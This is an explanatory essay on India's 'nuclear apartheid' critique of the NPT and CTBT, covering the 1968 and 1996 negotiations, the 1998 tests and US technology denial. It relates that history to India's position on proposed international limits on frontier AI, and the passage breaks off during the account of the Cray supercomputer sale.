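# India's "nuclear apartheid" argument and its position on international limits on AI

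## The nuclear treaty, the proposed limits on AI, and India's place in both

"Nuclear apartheid" is an Indian term for a world nuclear order said to apply one standard of security to the recognised nuclear powers and their allies and another to everyone else. The criticism is aimed mainly at the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring the weapons. India never signed the treaty, but in 2008 it obtained an exception to the related trade rules set by other governments while keeping its weapons.

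The "nuclear apartheid" argument has resurfaced as governments, companies and researchers discuss international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. India has many AI users but few frontier-scale resources of its own, so a limit could keep it in that position. Some Indian positions on AI draw on the nuclear history, while others only resemble it.

### The treaty's bargain

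The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The article names no country, but five met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so by then no other state could qualify. India first exploded a device in 1974, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of its arsenal.

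Under Article I the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. The article does not stop the five from building more for themselves. Under Article II every other member promises not to make or acquire the weapons. That promise covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member could not escape it by calling a test peaceful.

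Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon member to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all of its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. The article puts no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. That phrase includes countries outside the treaty, so suppliers inside it still had to attach conditions to what they sold India.

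In return, the non-nuclear members got Articles IV and VI. Article IV recognises the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every member, including the five nuclear powers, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no target number of warheads. This duty to negotiate is a different kind of obligation from Article II, where inspectors can check whether a country has complied.

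The division into two classes is also very hard to undo. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of them can block a change to the 1967 date. The treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide its future, and in May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. A country may leave on three months' notice. Any country may join at any time, but India would have to accept Article II and give up its weapons.

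India abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The IAEA's list of the votes shows 21 abstentions, including Brazil, Argentina and France, and four votes against. France later joined as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so abstaining in 1968 did not by itself signal permanent refusal. India has still not joined, for reasons that concern the treaty's division of states into those with recognised nuclear weapons and those that must forgo them.

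### Four kinds of limit on AI

People who speak of "limits on AI" may mean any of four arrangements, and a government can consistently accept one and reject another.

An AI treaty would most resemble the NPT in form if it limited what all its parties may build, for example by capping the size of new models and letting inspectors into data centres. No such treaty exists. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may be.

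A compute threshold is a measuring line, which a treaty, a domestic law or an export rule could each use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to correct the parameters afterwards.

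Some laws already use thresholds of this sort to trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. Neither law forbids training above its threshold, and limits that would do so exist only in proposals.

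Export controls are in force, and they don't require the agreement of the countries they affect. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for China in 2022, according to Business Today, an Indian business magazine. In 2026, restrictions extended to AI models when non-US individuals faced curbs on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in the middle of three tiers of access to chips, but Washington rescinded the rule that May.

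AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. AI companies' 2026 calls for "pacing the frontier" are looser still. Companies can revise these promises, and a government with no frontier developer on its territory has little say in the terms.

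The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A compute threshold would instead limit AI training runs by size, and the same threshold can apply to an American company and an Indian one. But a treaty could still divide countries by date if it barred new training above the threshold and let those who had already crossed it keep their models.

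### India's AI capacity

The Indian government supports AI through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of subsidised computing power, domestic models, datasets and training under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). It approved the mission in March 2024 with Rs 10,372 crore (a little over a billion US dollars) over five years. In June 2026, MeitY put the mission's shared pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, at more than 45,000, according to The Tribune's *Indias data centre capacity grows over four-fold to 1,575 MW since 2020* (2026). The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, hoped for about 100,000 by the end of the year.

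Private companies, not the state, buy, install and own most of these chips, and the government subsidises their use by startups and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*.

The count also overstates how much computing India does. A senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," and the government now expects the suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of the mission's GPUs sit unused. By August 2026 the government had sanctioned about 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, enough to keep 45,000 GPUs busy for roughly nine days. Spending has also been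 slow. According to ministry budget papers cited by Financial Express, the mission spent Rs 19.25 crore in the financial year to March 2025, and the government cut the following year's allocation from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore.

The mission has chosen 20 model proposals from 506 applications. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle more than text, and eight are for small language models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists the models already released, based on a minister's reply in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The best known are two models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup. BharatGen, a consortium, has released multilingual models. IIT Bombay leads it, according to PIB, the government's press office. A later addition is EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics,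 coding and reasoning.

Sarvam's larger model is a reasonable yardstick, because Sarvam trained it from scratch in India on the mission's computers. It scored 18 on a composite index of model ability in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), and the smaller model scored 12. Sarvam's previous model, which it built on a French one, had scored 8. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a revised version of the index with 58. The gap in money is wider. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than 150 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

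Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* gives 10.3 billion active parameters (the part of the model used for each token), and the company reports 12 trillion tokens of training data. By the compute formula, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the European threshold. This estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which add some compute. EKA-1, with 7.5 trillion tokens, comes to at most 1.2 × 10^24 operations. On these estimates, a ceiling of 10^25 would constrain neither model, but a ceiling of 10^24 might constrain EKA-1.

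India might not stay below the higher limit either. The first round of bidding under the mission covered 12,896 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If they ran together at 40 percent of their peak speed, a common working assumption, they would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. Ten companies won contracts in that round, so nobody can simply run the chips as one machine. But Sarvam has announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, and a limit that does not constrain India today could do so within a few years.

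Export controls are a more immediate constraint, because India buys almost everything it builds its models on from abroad. Nvidia supplies most of the mission's chips, and two other American companies, AMD and Intel, supply others. The government acknowledges on a page about Digital India that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The dependence extends to software. Nvidia describes how Sarvam pretrained its models with Nvidia's tools. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) notes that even a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates has agreed to fund in India, to run under Indian data rules, will use American chips.

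Indian companies also rely on other people's models. Singh's interviews with the industry for *India's AI compute race* found that many startups adapt existing open-source models instead of training their own. Pareekh Jain, a consultant, told Business Today that he expected immediate disruption for Indian firms and researchers if they lost ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He was less worried about the chips already in Indian data centres than about future chips, updates and technical support, which a foreign government could withhold to slow India down.

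### The question in dispute

India's complaint about the nuclear order could lead to three different positions on AI. India might object to any limits, because it wants the technology and expects to catch up. It might object only to unequal limits, and accept ones that applied equally to the United States and China. Or it might object mainly to limits that others set without it, in which case it could accept some inequality if it had a say in the rules.

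Much of what Indian officials say fits all three. In September 2026, while American companies were debating a slowdown, MeitY's position was that India had no reason to pause its research because it was not at the frontier, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. That position rejects a pause for India but leaves open whether India would support one for the leaders or accept a common ceiling later. Indian protests against export controls are similarly ambiguous, because those controls are both unequal and imposed from outside.

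India's response to a treaty that it had helped write, and that set the same limit for every country, would distinguish between the three positions. If India still refused to sign, inequality and exclusion could not fully explain its refusal. Nobody has offered India such a treaty, so the evidence has to come from how it has responded to other rules, starting with the nuclear treaty it refused in 1968.

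## The Indian case that the nuclear order was discriminatory

India helped negotiate two nuclear treaties and then refused to sign either. Its diplomats took part in the mid-1960s negotiations that produced the NPT, and in 1994 they joined the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Both times they objected that the text left five countries with weapons that everyone else had to do without. In 1965 India wanted the nuclear powers to stop building nuclear weapons, but by 1998 it was claiming the right to have its own.

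### Balanced obligations

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) negotiated the NPT in Geneva. India was one of its eight non-aligned members, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, so the subject was more urgent for India than for most of the others.

In 1965, after the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft non-proliferation treaty, non-aligned states responded with five principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted that November as Resolution 2028. A. Vinod Kumar lists them in *NPT@50*, a study of Indian government papers for IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. The treaty should have no loopholes that allow proliferation, balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions,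 and leave states in any region free to ban nuclear weapons from their territory.

India's argument was mostly about balance. In September 1967 its delegate, V.C. Trivedi, said that new countries acquired nuclear weapons because the existing powers kept making them, so a treaty that let those powers continue would not even prevent proliferation (ENDC, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He wanted the nuclear powers to freeze their stocks and end production under the same treaty that required other countries to give up the option of nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet drafts had only general words about disarmament, and he saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other." The negotiators later added Article VI, the duty to negotiate on disarmament, but without the deadline India wanted.

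In another ENDC debate that year, Trivedi said that non-proliferation meant stopping the production of weapons material in all countries. He did not regard this as compensation for India's restraint, and said that nobody wanted compensation.

Other countries made similar demands. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1360th Meeting* (1965), a delegate cited the Japanese foreign minister's view that nuclear and non-nuclear powers should share the sacrifices equally. But governments disagreed about what would count as balance. One delegate told the United Nations in 1966 that the superpowers' promises already provided enough of it. The Soviet Union had offered not to attack a non-nuclear country first if the other nuclear powers promised the same, and the United States had said it would try to protect countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons. Trivedi replied in 1967 that an assurance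 of help is not the same as security. He said countries in alliances might feel safe, but a treaty also had to protect non-aligned countries, including those that bordered a hostile nuclear power.

The word "apartheid" entered this dispute in 1967 and 1968, when Indian delegates, according to IDSA, called the US position on peaceful nuclear explosions "atomic apartheid." Many engineers in the 1960s thought such explosions might be useful for mining or moving earth. The United States wanted non-nuclear states to give up even these and buy the service commercially from countries that had the devices. The Indian complaint was about a monopoly on a technology, which is narrower than the national security argument behind the better-known Indian use of the word thirty years later.

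### What the government said to itself in 1968

India's public reasons for refusing the NPT followed from its demand for balance. In May 1968, India's ambassador told a UN committee that the treaty put all of its obligations on the states without nuclear weapons. The ambassador said it left the five nuclear powers free to develop their weapons, confirmed their special status and sent inspectors only to the other states (Dinshaw Mistry, *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1998).

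Government papers from the month before show that M.A. Husain, a senior diplomat, privately thought one of India's main objections was weak. Most governments saw the treaty as a way to stop nuclear weapons reaching new countries, so it was hard to insist that it should also disarm the countries that already had them. Husain wrote that India should keep making the argument anyway, to justify its decision not to sign. On 11 April he advised the Indian delegation to repeat the public objections but propose no amendments, because a proposal might imply that India would sign if it succeeded. He also warned against dwelling on China, because that might lead the nuclear powers to offer India more protection and might strengthen the campaign at home for an Indian bomb.

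A committee of senior civil servants rejected some of this advice a week later. But it told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament provisions and to say that they did not go far enough for India to sign. P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, then combined the papers into instructions. He wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, and the instructions referred to keeping the right to possess nuclear weapons. The delegation was to abstain in the vote and not lead any attempt to delay the treaty.

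Kumar concludes from this that Indian officials used idealism to disguise their pursuit of national interest. He stresses that the government had decided against the treaty before the final American and Soviet draft of March 1968, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. India had been criticising the earlier drafts since 1965, and Trivedi had gone through the August 1967 version almost article by article, so officials already knew the basic bargain and didn't need the final draft to reject it.

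The instruction to treat any improvement as insufficient is harder to reconcile with the public case. It suggests that officials wanted to keep the nuclear option for its own sake. It doesn't prove that India would have refused a treaty that also stopped the five nuclear powers from building weapons, since nobody expected such a treaty in April 1968. The nuclear option was under debate in New Delhi at the time. In November 1966, about forty-five Indian experts had met there for a week to examine nuclear weapons and foreign policy, according to Sondhi (1967).

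Security and discrimination fit together quite well as explanations of India's position, although historians who put security first are sometimes taken to have refuted the charge of discrimination. The treaty's 1967 cut-off recognised China as a nuclear power and excluded India. This unequal treatment mattered much more to India than to, say, Mexico because it favoured China, a recent enemy of India.

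Mexico's position also shows why most countries accepted the bargain. A country with no plans to build a bomb was better off with an unequal treaty than with none, because the NPT stopped its neighbours from building bombs and the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their arsenals either way. India usually replies that it got little of this benefit, because China already had nuclear weapons and Pakistan later acquired them outside the treaty.

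Still, India benefited from other countries' restraint and wanted the NPT to exist with them in it. Its delegation did not block the treaty in 1968. Mistry reports that when the members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, Indian officials privately did not want it to collapse. One article in the Indian press at the time called the treaty the only hedge against a world with many more nuclear states.

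### The 1988 plan and the permanent treaty

Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the most specific Indian alternative to the NPT at the United Nations in June 1988. His Action Plan would have eliminated all nuclear weapons in three stages by 2010. It would also have required countries able to build nuclear weapons, including India, to promise not to. Of India's nuclear proposals, this one fits best with a willingness to accept limits that apply equally to everyone. The nuclear powers did not take up the plan, so India never had to carry out its part.

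The plan had stages, and the CTBT belonged to the first. According to Mistry, India told the disarmament conference in Geneva in June 1994 that the nuclear powers had already reached many of that stage's goals for reductions. At the time, India supported the test ban. It wanted a permanent ban on explosions of any size, without exceptions, and it did not make its signature depend on a disarmament timetable.

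India's position hardened after the NPT conference of May 1995, which extended the treaty indefinitely. The members could instead have extended it for a fixed period or a series of periods, and Indonesia and eleven other countries proposed successive 25-year extensions. That would have given the non-nuclear states some leverage, since they could have threatened to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. In return for the indefinite extension, the nuclear powers accepted a set of principles that included a test ban by 1996 and talks on ending the production of weapons material. They also agreed to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, but accepted no date for completing the reductions.

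Pranab Mukherjee, then India's foreign minister, told the UN that October that the original idea had been a global balance of responsibilities, and that the balance "was never honoured". The same month, Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao complained that the nuclear powers had not even said they intended to abolish the weapons eventually. Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator on the test ban, later opened her account, *Negotiating the CTBT*, with Mukherjee's words.

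India also said that the extension had made the five arsenals legitimate for ever, which goes further than the treaty does. Article VI still applies, and in July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Under the extension, the difference between the five nuclear-weapon states and the other members lasts until those negotiations succeed. In practice, the five faced no penalty for failure. China tested a nuclear device four days after the conference ended, and France began a series of six tests in September 1995.

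India could have argued its case inside the conference. Pakistan and Israel, which were also outside the treaty, sent observers. Rao considered doing the same, but diplomats, security analysts and members of parliament objected, and India stayed away, so India can't fully blame other governments for leaving it out of the conference's decision.

### The test ban and the 44 states

India had asked for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement". By January 1996 it had added two conditions, the first of which was a link to disarmament. In the opening week of that year's session, India presented three papers tying the treaty's preamble and entry into force to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Ghose later said that India was flexible about the dates and mainly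 wanted a firm commitment.

The second condition was a broader ban. The draft treaty prohibited only nuclear explosions. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains that India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover computer simulations and subcritical tests (laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction). India reasoned that countries with data from hundreds of past explosions could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory. The five had carried out about 2,000 tests between them, and India had carried out one. A ban on explosions alone would therefore apply equally to all of them but restrict India more.

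That is a serious argument, but nobody knew how to verify a ban on laboratory work, and India itself had asked in 1993 for a treaty that inspectors could verify. John Holum, who ran the US arms control agency, also argued that a ban on explosions would severely restrict several new kinds of weapon even if laboratory work continued. He warned that making one goal wait for the other would probably achieve neither.

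Ghose announced on 20 June 1996 that India would not accept the treaty. She said that India "could not accept the legitimacy" of some countries relying on nuclear weapons while denying others that right, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She also gave a new reason, national security, saying that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes and that India would therefore accept no restraint on its own capability while others refused to disarm. Three months earlier, India had told the same conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security.

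The dispute then moved to the rule for bringing the treaty into force. Most treaties take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, regardless of which ones. An early draft of the CTBT instead required ratification by 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories, including India. On 26 June India withdrew its stations, which would have taken it off the list and let the treaty take effect without it. Two days later the chairman produced a new text, in which Article XIV required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, again including India.

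Under this rule, the ban binds nobody until all 44 have ratified. India called the clause coercive, partly because the sponsors had written it after India announced its refusal, a point that I.K. Gujral, the foreign minister, stressed to parliament (Lok Sabha record, 1996). The clause would also make India answerable for the failure of a treaty that most of the world wanted. If ratifications were slow, the article provided for a conference on how to speed them up, and Indian officials feared that the measures could include sanctions. India proposed that the treaty instead take effect after any 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

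Britain, Russia and China insisted on the list, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. They had a reasonable case, since a test ban that left out a country able to test would be incomplete, and Pakistan said it could not accept a restraint that did not apply to India. The United States, like most other countries, preferred a looser rule, but it did not want to reopen a nearly finished text.

India's objection was weak as a legal complaint, because the clause set a condition for the treaty's entry into force but imposed no duty on India, which remained free to refuse. The chairman formally said so, and the US secretary of state offered written assurances that the clause did not provide for sanctions. Gujral replied that one country's promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty. The objection was much stronger as a description of the pressure on India, since the sponsors had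 put India back on the list just after it had tried to withdraw.

The same clause also gave each of the 44 states, including India, the power to block the CTBT for the rest of the world, and the treaty has never entered into force. Before the final draft appeared, Mexico's delegate had said that requiring particular states to ratify could itself be discriminatory, because it made their interests more important than everyone else's.

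India blocked agreement on the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which approved it in September by 158 votes to 3. Prakash Shah, India's ambassador to the UN, said afterwards that India had not lobbied for votes and was ready to stand alone, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). He added that almost every non-aligned country that spoke had shared India's objections. Most of them signed anyway, so the complaint about inequality cannot by itself explain why India refused.

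The US negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, charged that India was "insincere" and opposed the test ban only to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL 1996). Most of the other countries had already given up that option under the NPT, so the ban added almost no new restriction for them, while for India it was the main constraint being proposed. This supports Ledogar's account of India's motive, but it also makes the non-aligned countries' signatures poor evidence that the treaty was fair to India.

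Mistry also points to party politics. Candidates attacked the CTBT in the campaign before India's elections of May 1996, and the weak coalition that took office afterwards gained support by opposing it. India's official statements then began to include national security and sovereignty, which had wider popular appeal than disarmament. The timing fits the change in tone between March and June, but it fits the rest of India's position less well, because India had started asking for a ban on laboratory tests in June 1995 and for a disarmament timetable in January 1996, under the previous government.

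### Jaswant Singh's "nuclear apartheid"

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998. India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and Pakistan followed with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The argument of Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) runs roughly as follows:

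1. The security interests of all nations are equal and legitimate.
2. The nuclear powers keep their weapons because they think deterrence protects them. If deterrence works for them, there is no reason why it should not work for India.
3. The indefinite extension of the NPT has made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent.
4. Much of the world shelters under the weapons of an ally, and India does not.
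5. China and Pakistan both threaten India, and China has helped Pakistan's nuclear programme.
6. Therefore the world must choose between disarmament for everyone and equal security for everyone. As the nuclear powers will not disarm, India may have its own deterrent.

Straight after the passage on alliances, Jaswant Singh uses the word "apartheid" for "differentiated standards of national security", one standard for countries that nuclear weapons protect and another for countries they do not. He does not discuss race in the essay. His division between protected and unprotected countries differs from the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons and count as non-nuclear under the treaty, but on his account they are on the privileged side because the United States protects them.

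In a newspaper article that August, Singh (1998) had used the word more loosely. He wrote that "nuclear apartheid" comes into operation whenever India "claims a place in the sun", and he objected to a "semicolonial and inferior status", which is a complaint about rank. A guarantee from an ally could address the complaint about security, but it would worsen the complaint about rank because India would then depend on another country's weapons.

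His claim about alliances is also too broad. He counts all of the Americas as protected because they belong to the Organization of American States, which leaves only Africa and southern Asia outside. But the organisation is not a nuclear alliance, and Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia made similar agreements in the 1990s. Dozens of countries therefore accepted the NPT with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's promise to use them in their defence. Unlike most of them, India had a nuclear-armed neighbour with which it had fought a war. The essay is therefore more convincing when it argues from the danger India faced than when it argues that states should be treated equally.

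The 1968 papers also complicate the history. Jaswant Singh says that Indira Gandhi, prime minister from 1966, searched in vain for international guarantees of India's security. But Husain advised playing down China so that the nuclear powers would not offer more assurances, which suggests that by April 1968 some officials were no longer trying very hard to get such guarantees.

The point about deterrence is the hardest to answer. If Britain may keep nuclear weapons because it feels safer with them, it is difficult to say why India may not. The best reply concerns the number of nuclear states rather than India's character. Each new one adds to the chances of an accident, a theft or a war, so the world may reasonably want to stop at five even though the first five had no special claim. On this view the NPT is unfair, but abandoning it would be worse. Jaswant Singh could answer that the countries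 asking for this restraint should share the burden, much as Trivedi said in 1967.

But any country that fears a nuclear neighbour could use the same principle, and Pakistan has at least as good a claim as India. Jaswant Singh partly accepts this, writing that Pakistan is now a nuclear-weapon state as well. He still calls China's help to Pakistan a flagrant violation of the NPT. That help may have violated the treaty after China joined in 1992, but not before. A critic who thinks the NPT is unjust also needs to explain why their complaint is that China breached it.

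Shampa Biswas, a political scientist, has made criticisms of the nuclear order close to India's without accepting India's remedy. In the title of a 2001 article on "nuclear apartheid" as a political position, she asks whether race can serve as a "postcolonial resource". Her later book, *Nuclear desire*, argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons draw attention away from a hierarchy that benefits powerful states. But she calls herself a nuclear abolitionist in an interview with Jadaliyya, an online magazine. One can agree with Jaswant Singh that the order is unequal and still think that an Indian bomb makes it worse.

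### Abolishing the privilege or sharing it

The essay's choice between disarmament and equal security combines a demand to end the privilege of having nuclear weapons with a demand to extend it. Jaswant Singh presented the two as alternatives in his August article, where he wrote that the international nuclear order must either "be reviewed" or "be made inclusive". For a long time India could make both demands at once, because the nuclear powers had not disarmed and India had no openly acknowledged weapons of its own. The tests suggested that equal security mattered more to the government than disarmament.

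India's 1998 nuclear tests did little for disarmament. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT gave up a weapon because of them, and Pakistan tested within weeks. The countries that had joined the NPT without an ally's protection were no better off. India gained a deterrent and some of what Jaswant Singh called "strategic autonomy", meaning freedom from dependence on any one foreign power.

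The clearest evidence is that India softened its opposition to the CTBT after its May 1998 tests. In September 1996 it had told the General Assembly that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". Within days of the tests it offered to consider some of the treaty's undertakings. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the UN that India wanted to conclude its talks on joining successfully, so as not to delay the treaty beyond September 1999. The treaty still had no timetable for disarmament, still allowed laboratory tests, and still named India in Article XIV. The main difference was that India now had data from five more explosions. India didn't sign, and it was under much less pressure to do so after the US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999.

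This reversal suggests that India could accept an unequal treaty once it was closer to the favoured side. A more charitable reading is that India had objected only to giving up a capability before others did, and the tests removed that problem. Even so, India's signature would have given the countries still without weapons nothing they could not have had in 1996.

Jaswant Singh argued that restraint has to come from strength, and that India had not given up on disarmament. India had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, stopped testing, and offered to negotiate an end to the production of weapons material. He also pointed out that India was the only nuclear-armed state to support the International Court's 1996 opinion. These positions support his defence somewhat, but India gave up little by taking them while the other nuclear powers showed no sign of disarming. An end to new production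 would even preserve the existing differences in stockpiles. Ghose had said in 1996 that the world already had too much weapons material for a production ban to solve the main problem.

He also does not accept that other countries decide who is a nuclear power, and calls India's new status an "objective reality" that needs nobody's permission. But under the NPT India remained a non-nuclear state after the tests, and its leaders went on seeking recognition. Hamidi (2019) argues in *Law as discursive resource* that the treaty's line between nuclear and non-nuclear states helps to create the positions that governments then fight over. This may help explain why India still sought recognition, since its standing with other governments depended on that line even though its weapons did not.

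Those who attribute the tests mainly to party politics point to the speed of the decision. The BJP ordered the tests within two months of taking office, and earlier governments had faced the same neighbours without testing. Jaswant Singh replied that a party seeking votes would have needed only one simple device, whereas India had tested several types. The variety shows that the scientists wanted useful data, but it does little to explain why the politicians gave the order when they did. The change of government probably explains the timing better than it explains India's ability to test or its case for testing, both of which were decades old.

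Indian peace campaigners, including the journalist Praful Bidwai, opposed the tests as a departure from the country's long campaign against nuclear weapons. Jayaprakash (2020), an official of India's Coalition for Nuclear Disarmament and Peace, used the government's own vocabulary to accuse it of defending a world divided into "nuclear-haves and nuclear-have-nots", a division it had condemned for decades. India had stayed out of the 2017 negotiations on a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members alike, and so seems to have refused the very equal treaty it used to demand. However, the other nuclear-armed states also stayed out, and joining would have required India to disarm while China and Pakistan kept their weapons.

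Chemical weapons are a fairer test of whether India accepts equal limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban and inspection rules to every member. India took part in the negotiations and ratified the convention in September 1996, a week before it voted against the CTBT. It then declared and destroyed its own stockpile. Giving up chemical weapons was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a nuclear option, since they had never been central to India's defence against China. But India still accepted a binding and intrusive ban before the United States, Russia or China had ratified it.

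## Technology denial and the 2008 nuclear deal

After India's 1974 nuclear test, foreign suppliers began refusing to provide it with reactor fuel, and later with computers and rocket technology. Indians call these refusals "technology denial". India faced them because it kept a nuclear programme outside the NPT. In 2008 the same suppliers agreed to resume nuclear trade with India.

### The Tarapur fuel dispute

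India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. The United States didn't accept this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in direct response to the test. The group's members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

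In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Squassoni (2008) describes as an attempt to tighten the criteria for nuclear cooperation and reshape the fuel cycle. A country without recognised nuclear weapons could now buy American reactor fuel only if it accepted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspections at all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself. The Indian news site ThePrint notes that the act treated India as a non-nuclear state even though it had exploded a nuclear device.

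The new law conflicted with a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to supply fuel for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial of the time in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that the new condition had "in effect abrogated" this commitment. It also complained that a late shipment of 7.6 tonnes of uranium had already reduced the plant's output. The complaint was fair about Tarapur, where India allowed inspections. But India did not let inspectors into the rest of its programme, and American critics were thinking of CIRUS.

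President Jimmy Carter tried to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, said it could not approve two Indian applications. Carter overruled it a month later and authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) wrote that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and that India might then feel free to reprocess its used fuel, which would yield plutonium. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

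Congress could block the fuel shipment only if both houses voted against it. The House rejected it 298 to 98, but the Senate let it through 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel instead, and the inspections continued.

The reactors kept running, so the pressure achieved little. But Indian officials had seen a later American law override a long-term contract, which is probably why they asked for so many fuel supply guarantees in 2006. American policy was also less uniform than the word "denial" suggests. Sarkar (2018) finds both an economic and a political logic in it. Some State Department officials wanted the United States to lead in selling reactors because other suppliers might impose weaker safeguards.

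### The two Cray supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower computers took more than 150 hours, by which time most of the ten days had passed. The supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. American officials worried about both uses and feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

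The first dispute was about who would control a computer the US planned to sell to India. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a tentative agreement in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The US had reportedly stopped insisting that Americans operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India had opposed both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

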